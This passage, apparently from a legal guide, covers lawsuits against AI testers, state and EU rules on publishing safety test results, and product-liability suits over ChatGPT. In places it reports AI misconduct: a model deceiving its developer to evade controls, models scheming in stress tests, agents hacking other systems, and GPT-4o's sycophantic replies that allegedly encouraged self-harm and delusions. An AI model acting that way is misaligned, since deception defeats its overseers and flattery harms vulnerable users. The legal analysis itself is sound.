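- Some states have no such law, and Congress hasn't passed a national one. The federal appeals court that covers Texas won't apply the Texas law in federal court, so where a company sues can matter as much as what it alleges.
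- California's law exempts statements a business makes about a competitor's products to promote its own.

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits with a cross-border element, and member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law. Britain's equivalent covers only lawsuits about economic crime, so it would rarely help an AI tester.

### X Corp.'s suits against its critics

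Two suits by X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, show how much depends on the court. In July 2023, X first sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had reported that ten reinstated accounts would earn the platform up to $19 million a year in advertising. X said that CCDH's publications had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars. It accused CCDH of hacking, interfering with a contract, and breaking the terms of service by scraping posts (copying them automatically). It didn't claim defamation, which would have required it to prove that the publications were false.

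Judge Charles Breyer dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc.* in March 2024, writing that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X admitted that it would have suffered none of its alleged damages if the center (CCDH) had scraped the posts without publishing anything. Breyer ruled that CCDH couldn't have foreseen the lost advertising when it accepted the terms in 2019, years before Musk bought the company and restored banned accounts. He also objected to X using a contract claim to seek compensation for harm to its reputation.

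A red-teamer could use the second argument more easily than the first. Someone who opens an account to test a chatbot and publish its failures can hardly say that bad publicity for the developer was unforeseeable.

X appealed. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned the damages claim at the hearing, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, so CCDH has been defending itself for more than three years despite winning in the lower court.

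The second suit has gone much worse for the defendant. In November 2023 the watchdog group Media Matters published screenshots of major brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued in federal court in Texas for business disparagement and interference with its contracts. X didn't deny that the advertisements had appeared beside the posts, but alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, refreshed the page until their posts and advertisements appeared together, and presented the result as what ordinary users see.

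Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's lawsuit against Media Matters in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In September 2025, he refused for a second time to move the case to California, as Media Matters had requested (Koenig, 2025, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*). In April 2026, a Texas judge ordered the group to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). The case appears to be continuing, with no final decision on whether the report was false or misleading.

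X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reported that the Ninth Circuit let those suits continue because Media Matters had waited too long to object. The group said it had spent millions of dollars fighting X, and it had laid off staff by August 2024. Robertson's *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics* attributed the layoffs to the litigation.

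The cost of defending a lawsuit over its findings could force a small nonprofit to close before it could win. Organizations that regularly publish critical tests should get quotes for media liability insurance, which can pay for a defense even when the claim is weak.

### Visa bans on researchers

Careful wording offers little protection if a government objects to the research itself. In December 2025 the State Department barred five people from the United States over what it called efforts to make American platforms censor Americans. One was Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). He is a lawful permanent resident, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had declared him deportable. A court temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

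The press reports about these measures were accurate, and *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (D.D.C. 2026) sets out the record. Rubio announced the policy in May 2025 as a measure against foreign officials. By December, the State Department was instructing consular officers by cable to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, "compliance" or "trust and safety". Officers who found such work were to look for a way to refuse the visa. The government has acknowledged the cable but hasn't released it.

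The coalition, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, said that some of its noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public. On July 14, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by penalizing a viewpoint. The suspension also covers people outside the coalition, but the government can still act against a researcher on other grounds. In late November, the policy was still suspended and the coalition was waiting for a ruling on its request to clarify the order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

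The government's complaints against the five were about social media and news sites, not tests of AI models. But someone who tests chatbots for hate speech or election falsehoods does work similar to CCDH's, and might well describe it as "trust and safety" on a résumé. If she isn't a US citizen, she should speak to an immigration lawyer before traveling to or from the United States.

### Writing the sentences

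Most of what protects a report in court also makes it better research:

- Put the model version and test date in the claim itself, because the developer may have changed the model since and an undated claim can become false. Say whether the tests used the app or a direct connection for programmers.
- Count the failed tries, and describe the search for the prompt as well as the final test.
- Besides the grading criteria, say whether the graders knew which company's model they were reading. If an AI model did the grading, a person should check a sample.
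- Write what the model did before writing what it can do. A single success justifies "the model can produce this answer". "The model can help people make weapons" needs evidence that the answer is correct and that someone could use it.
- Leave out motives. One of the statements X complained about was that it "doesn't care about hate speech", which is much harder to support than a count of posts.
- Hold the headline, the press release and social media posts to the same standard, because a company can sue over those too.

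Suppose the researcher's first draft says: "Company A's chatbot teaches anyone to make chemical weapons, and the company doesn't care." She hasn't tested it on "anyone", her chemist hasn't said that the answers would produce a weapon, and she can't know what the company cares about. A stronger version would be:

> "In 50 tries of this prompt pattern on November 23, 2026, version 2.1 of Company A's model gave dangerous chemical advice 34 times, or 68% (95% Wilson interval about 54% to 79%). A chemist judged 20 of those 34 answers accurate enough to be a concern."

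For developer C, which never replied, she should write "I wrote on December 7 and 14 and had received no reply by February 8". She should not write "C ignored my warnings", because she doesn't know whether anyone there read them.

The interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. If she repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals she calculated this way would contain the pattern's true success rate. The Wilson method uses this formula:

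(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.68), *n* is the number of tries (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.667 plus or minus 0.125. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives a similar range, about 55% to 81%, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a pattern failed all 50 times, that formula would give an interval of exactly zero to zero, even though 50 failures don't prove that the pattern can never work.

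The interval doesn't account for how she chose the pattern. Suppose she had tried 20 wordings 50 times each, and each had a true success rate of 50%. The best of the 20 would typically score about 63% by luck. If she published only that score, she would overstate the danger, and a developer's lawyer could accuse her of doing what Suzuki accused *Consumer Reports* of. To avoid this, she should settle on one wording, run 50 new tries and report that result, along with the number of wordings she tried first.

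The interval also assumes that the tries were independent and that the chemist graded them correctly.

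## Working out what a developer must publish and may withhold

The hypothetical researcher could legally abandon her report at any point, but large developers must now report on their own tests. California requires the biggest developers to publish summaries of their results, New York will do the same from January 1, 2027, and the EU expects them to give officials much fuller results. All three let developers withhold some details, and a company that sells in all three places must satisfy all three sets of rules.

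### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger and how it uses outside testers. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

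A large frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

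The assessments under SB 53 only have to cover catastrophic risks, those that could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. The law therefore doesn't require a developer to publish a finding that its chatbot gives women worse career advice or encourages a teenager to starve herself.

The developer also doesn't have to publish anything about a model it hasn't released, and letting an outsider evaluate the model doesn't count as a release. It must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, lawmakers dropped that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

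Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents on the law's list involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

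A developer has no duty to report an incident when a model schemes in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but might have one if the model does the same during ordinary work. This seems sensible, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to run the tests. It's less clear whether they must report behavior that a test wasn't designed to look for.

### True sentences that mislead

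SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban extends beyond official reports, so an executive could violate it in an interview. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

A developer can remove information from its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not just to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the original for five years.

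Developers can easily get around this rule, though, because the law requires only summaries. They can leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything, and then they have nothing to explain. The main protection for readers is the ban on misleading statements. A summary that describes nine reassuring tests and omits an alarming tenth could break the law even if every sentence in it is true.

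The redaction rule also doesn't cover reports by outside evaluators. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment, the contract between them governed the redactions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor first signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53 word for word, including the rules on redactions and false statements. It differs in a few important ways:

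- Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The clock starts when they determine that one has occurred, or when they know enough to reasonably believe it has.
- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. California asks only how it "approaches" them.
- A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies its owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of oversight.
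- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so developers may have to publish more without any new vote by the legislature.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

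Both states' main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a huge model has duties under both laws, but neither law fines it for failing to publish its transparency report.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers are unlikely to run a separate version of a model for each state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the fines are the same as New York's.

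### The EU's fuller, more private report

The EU's AI Act puts its main safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. But the Act doesn't require them to publish the test results. The main thing they must publish is a summary of the training data.

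The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills in the details. It is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A developer that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include:

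- all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an explanation of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
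- any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

The random examples make it harder for a developer to show officials only its best-looking results. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it. A developer that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith can have up to 15 more business days to send the full report, provided it sends an interim version at once.

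The public gets much less, because signatories have to publish a summarized version of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Unlike the American laws, the Code doesn't require them to explain what they removed.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
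| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations. The Code covers only signatories |
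| What must be public | Safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | The same, with a more detailed framework | Training-data summary and, under the Code, summaries of the framework and Model Report where necessary |
| What goes only to officials | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | The same | Full Model Report and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
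| What the developer can remove | Trade secrets and details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect, with an explanation | The same | From the public summary, sensitive commercial details and anything that weakens safeguards. From the full report, only what national security law requires |
| Main maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

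For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is about $600 million.

The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

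The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these rules yet, though it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other systems. Companies that didn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that their own way of complying is good enough.

### Getting results out of the government

Journalists and researchers will want to use freedom-of-information laws to request the many results that go only to officials, but they will often fail. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law. New York also exempts incident reports and clearly meant to exempt internal-use summaries, but the exemption cites the wrong section of the act. A requester could try to use that error to get the summaries, though the state could still rely on its general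 exemption for trade secrets.

The public will get annual reports that combine incidents and leave out the companies' names. California's are due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. If only one or two companies report an incident in a year, officials may struggle to say anything useful without identifying them.

Whether someone can get a test result from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act depends largely on who produced it. If a developer gave the result to the agency, the agency can usually withhold it as confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper asked for the amount individual stores earned from food stamps. The Supreme Court held that the government could withhold the figures because the stores kept them private and the government had promised to do the same. The stores didn't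 have to prove that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. The government could almost certainly also withhold unpublished safety test results that a developer shared under a confidentiality agreement.

The exemption is weaker if the government ran the test itself, because it covers only information "obtained from a person" outside the government. In 2010, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Federal Reserve couldn't use the exemption to withhold details of emergency loans it had made. By the same reasoning, a federal institute's scores for a publicly available model may not be the developer's confidential information, unless they reveal something the developer supplied privately. The government could still claim that the scores are classified or part of its internal deliberations, as it did with parts of the White House's testing framework.

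A report can lose some of its protection when officials pass it on. California's exemption doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a copy, though the federal exemption for business information would probably protect the copy. The same problem could arise if states share more reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they do this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. The states would first need to agree on how to handle records requests.

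In the EU, people can ask the Commission for a Model Report under its access-to-documents rules. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It doesn't have to weigh the public interest if disclosure would undermine public security, so a report on biological weapons would be very hard to get.

### Can the government make a developer speak?

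The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. A developer could argue that SB 53 makes it take a public position on how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe, which is a speculative and disputed question.

The most useful precedent for this argument is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects.

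A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on the risk of children seeing harmful material, even though the state was supposed to keep those reports confidential. Sending results only to officials therefore doesn't fully answer the First Amendment argument.

California's best reply is that governments routinely require companies to disclose facts about their products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The number of times a model helped with a dangerous task is a fact. How much danger this creates is closer to an opinion, but SB 53 lets the developer choose its own thresholds and describe its conclusions in its own words. The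 legislature also noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which makes it harder for them to argue that the duty is too burdensome.

The two Ninth Circuit cases also concerned what people may read and say online, whereas SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That difference seems important to me, but a court could still separate the facts in a risk report from the predictions and strike down the duty to publish the predictions.

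Developers can also argue that forced disclosure takes their property. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law under which tobacco companies could have lost the trade secrets in their ingredient lists. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the publication duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act are constitutional. The closest ruling on an AI law concerns a different California statute, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Because the ruling was early and concerned training data, it helps the states only modestly in defending SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

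### What Washington might change

The Trump administration wants a single national standard. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, it told federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration singled out laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

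The president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The administration would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a win in court. California and New York both let their agencies accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports instead of their own. Neither state allows this for the transparency reports.

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that none would override stronger state laws. Even if one passed, states could still require more publication. Developers should therefore prepare for January 1 as if the state laws will stay in force.

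### One test result under three laws

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code tests a new model in January 2027. With the safeguards off, the model helps biology students with no virology training plan most of the steps for making a dangerous virus. With them on, it refuses nearly all of the same requests. The developer wants to release the model in the United States and the EU in March.

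The developer should first check how a second group of students does with textbooks and an ordinary search engine. This comparison is good science, and it matters legally because both states' laws exclude information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. If the second group does just as well, the result may not show a catastrophic risk under either law, but the developer must deal with the result if the group using the model does much better.

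In January the developer doesn't have to publish anything. No one has been hurt, so it has no critical safety incident to report. If its staff are using the model, any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use belongs in its next confidential summaries to California and New York. If the developer shelves the model and nobody uses it, the American public may never hear about the test. The EU's AI Act would still require the developer to tell the Commission within two weeks that it had a model above the computing threshold.

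By the release in March, California and New York require a public summary of the assessment and its result. The developer can't report only the reassuring refusal rate. It could write:

> "With safeguards switched off, the model gave people without specialist training substantial help in planning a biological weapon. With safeguards on, it refused nearly all of the same requests. We have removed the tasks and example answers because they could help someone make a weapon."

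The last sentence describes the redaction and justifies it on grounds of public safety. The developer can also leave out how its filters work, because those details would help people get around them. Removing the first sentence would be much harder to justify, because it contains no instructions.

The developer should give the AI Office everything, including the scores and at least five random examples from each relevant test. Some of those examples may contain dangerous biological details, so the developer shouldn't email them. Sending them from California to Brussels might also require an American export license. The Code allows redactions that national security laws require, and export controls may count as such laws, but the developer should settle this with an export lawyer and the AI Office well before March.

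Suppose the developer instead runs the test in May, two months after release. Neither state law clearly requires it to update its transparency report until it releases a new or substantially modified model, though its own framework may require action sooner. But the developer would have to stop telling people that the model poses little biological risk, because it would know this was misleading. Under the Code, however, if the test materially undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the risk, the developer must update its Model Report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

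If someone then used the model to make a virus and a person died, the developer would have 10 days under the Code to report the death after learning of the model's involvement. The state laws would require a report only if the death were a critical safety incident. A single death might not qualify, because a catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. But an incident includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which could cover the first death in a larger outbreak. The developer should report the death to both states rather than spend New York's 72 hours debating whether it qualifies. If more people are in imminent danger, it should also call the public health authorities within 24 hours.

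## Anticipating how findings are used in court

Lawyers who want to sue a developer are among the readers of its published test results. Those representing people who say ChatGPT harmed them already quote OpenAI's system cards and blog posts. Keeping results private gives a company only limited protection, because a court can order it to hand them over.

### How a finding becomes evidence

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. But they let people use a company's own statements against it. If a system card reports that a model gave dangerous advice in 30 of 100 tests, an injured user can show a jury that figure. The developer can't use the card as easily and would usually need a witness who can explain the tests.

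A finding, including one reported by an outsider, can also show that the developer knew about a danger. The hypothetical researcher's December 7 messages would help prove that the developers had heard about the jailbreak by then, even if a judge excluded her report as proof that the jailbreak worked.

California law, which governs many of the suits against OpenAI, shows why this matters:

| Claim | What the injured person must prove | How a finding can help them | How it can help the developer |
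|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was less safe than ordinary users expect, or its design caused the harm and the company can't show that the benefits outweigh the risks | Shows the danger, and perhaps a safer design | Shows that the safer design didn't work |
| Failure to warn | The company knew of the risk, or could have known from the science of the time, and didn't warn adequately | Shows what it knew | Shows that it told people |
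| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care | Shows that it released the model despite a bad result | Shows that it tested carefully and fixed what it found |
| Punitive damages | Clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, such as consciously disregarding people's safety | Shows that managers knew and went ahead | Shows that managers acted on the result |

The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel system was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. A boy suffered severe burns in such a crash, and a jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award, partly because Ford's managers had known about the tests and could have fixed the car cheaply.

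Courts haven't resolved whether a chatbot is a "product" under these rules. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### What two complaints quote

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT, which Adam used with the GPT-4o model, had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed later that year, relies on two OpenAI publications to argue that the company knew its safeguards were failing.

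One is the GPT-5 system card of August 7, 2025, which also gave scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The complaint infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, and accuses it of having "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

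The other is a blog post that OpenAI published on the day the family sued. In it, the company acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. The complaint calls this an admission that OpenAI had hidden a dangerous flaw.

Both documents are good evidence that the flaw existed, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive, because both came out about four months after he died. The blog post says the company had learned about the problem "over time" but gives no date. Even the complaint leaves open whether OpenAI discovered the flaw before releasing GPT-4o or in the months afterward. The family would probably need internal documents to settle that. OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. It has argued in court that he misused ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

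Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in spring 2025. He alleges that GPT-4o had encouraged his delusion that he was Jesus Christ. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, dated July 1, 2026, takes several numbers from an October 2025 OpenAI post. According to the complaint, OpenAI found that its models responded as it wanted only 27% of the time in challenging mental health conversations. The complaint concludes that GPT-4o was probably giving unsafe or undesirable answers in about 73% of "critical mental health interactions".

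That doesn't follow. According to the complaint itself, the 27% figure came from models released after Lines's suicide attempt, and a score on challenging conversations doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary ones. The complaint also contains an arithmetic error. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For the 800 million users given in the complaint, that is 560,000 people, not about 800,000 as it states.

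Both complaints also quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this in late April 2025 about an update it had released a few days earlier and then withdrawn. By then Adam had died and Lines had attempted suicide, so OpenAI can argue that the statement described a different version of the model.

A developer can't stop opponents from quoting its findings selectively, but it can make this harder by stating the model version, the test date and how it chose the test cases next to each score. The complaints are only one side's account, and neither case appears to have reached a verdict.

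Lines's lawyers also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Under that law, a developer couldn't use a stress test report that describes a model scheming on its own initiative to make that argument.

### When publishing counts as a warning

Both complaints include a claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. A company can defend against such a claim by showing that it publicly disclosed the risk. Whether this works depends on who saw the warning and what information it contained.

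A system card is a poor way to warn teenagers or their parents, who will probably never open it. A message inside the app would work much better, especially if it appeared once a conversation had become long and warned that the safeguards may work less well from then on. The message should also explain what to do and name the risk, because a parent who read "The model may behave unexpectedly" wouldn't learn that there was any risk of self-harm.

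Publication helps the developer more when its customer is another business. California's Supreme Court held in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning a knowledgeable buyer, if it can reasonably rely on that buyer to protect or warn the people who use the finished product. A hospital that builds an app on a model is much more likely than a patient to read the system card. The developer should still send the hospital the important findings directly.

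A warning doesn't excuse every defect. A court may still decide that the developer should have fixed a dangerous flaw if it could have done so at reasonable cost, even if every user had read the warning.

### Using a later fix against the developer

Developers usually want to announce safety improvements, but an announcement may suggest that the old version was defective. Federal courts don't allow evidence of a later fix to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to make their products safer. A plaintiff can still use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company says it wasn't.

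California's state courts give companies less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a vehicle maker had switched from an aluminum gearbox housing to a stronger metal after an accident. The state's Supreme Court let the injured man use the change as evidence of a design defect. It held that California's rule against using later fixes as evidence covers only negligence and similar fault. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one fix out of evidence.

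This matters for OpenAI because the Raines and Lines both sued in state court in San Francisco. According to Lines's complaint, GPT-4o refused to play a divine being when he asked it to in October 2025, soon after OpenAI had announced better responses to people in distress. His lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore "had the tools" to prevent his delusions all along. The refusal shows that a safer response was possible by October, but his lawyers would need more evidence to show that OpenAI could have produced it in March.

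Even in federal court, the protection covers the fix but usually not the investigation that led to it. If a developer tests a model after an accident and finds the cause, the injured person can often use the test report as evidence.

### Suits over the safety statement itself

An injured user generally has to prove that the product caused the injury, but a state can sue under its consumer protection law simply because a company misled people about safety. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on this basis on June 1, 2026. Under Florida law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances".

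The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and had undergone adequate safety testing. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users there, so the total could be enormous if a court counted each user as a separate violation.

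The complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew about the danger. The report said that the model, given unsafe input, might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". This helps Florida show knowledge, but it also lets OpenAI reply that it disclosed the problem publicly. Florida's best answer is that ordinary customers saw advertisements, not technical reports. A caveat in a long research document may not cure a misleading advertisement. The complaint describes advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a farm and a tamale business, and says they never mentioned that it could be wrong.

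The complaint also relies on tests by people outside OpenAI. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and got detailed plans for drug use and self-injury. A *Mother Jones* reporter pretended to plan a mass shooting. A psychiatrist tested several chatbots and found that, 90% of the time, they supported a depressed teenager's idea of spending a month alone in her bedroom. This figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT did so. Outside testers should report results for each model separately, since a state may use their average against one company. They might also have to testify, because their reports are usually hearsay if the state uses them to prove that the results are true.

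On October 14, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed similar suits, each in its own state courts. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the accusations also cover AI agents that hack.

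OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. "No system can be perfect," it said in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court has decided whether the states' allegations are true, but developers have good reason to take such suits seriously. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

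Specific statements are the riskiest. "We tested this model thoroughly for self-harm" is a factual claim that a lawyer can check against the test records. Judges often dismiss vague boasts, such as a promise to put safety first, as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on.

### What investors can sue over

Investors can sue if a misleading safety claim affected the price they paid for their shares. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement and that they lost money as a result. The rule also covers private companies that sell shares. Lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", and Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) treats it as a separate legal risk. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission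 charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

Staying silent about a bad test result usually isn't fraud under this rule. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the rule to sue over a pure omission. They can sue over a half-truth, though, so a company that describes only its reassuring tests takes a bigger risk than one that says nothing.

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement filed before such a sale. If a registration statement is materially misleading, people who bought the shares can recover money from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The law that protects many cautious predictions by public companies doesn't cover initial public offerings.

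An S-1 has to describe the main risks to the business. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Warnings like this can protect a company because investors can't easily complain about a risk they read about before buying. But a company can get into trouble by writing that something "could" happen when it already has.

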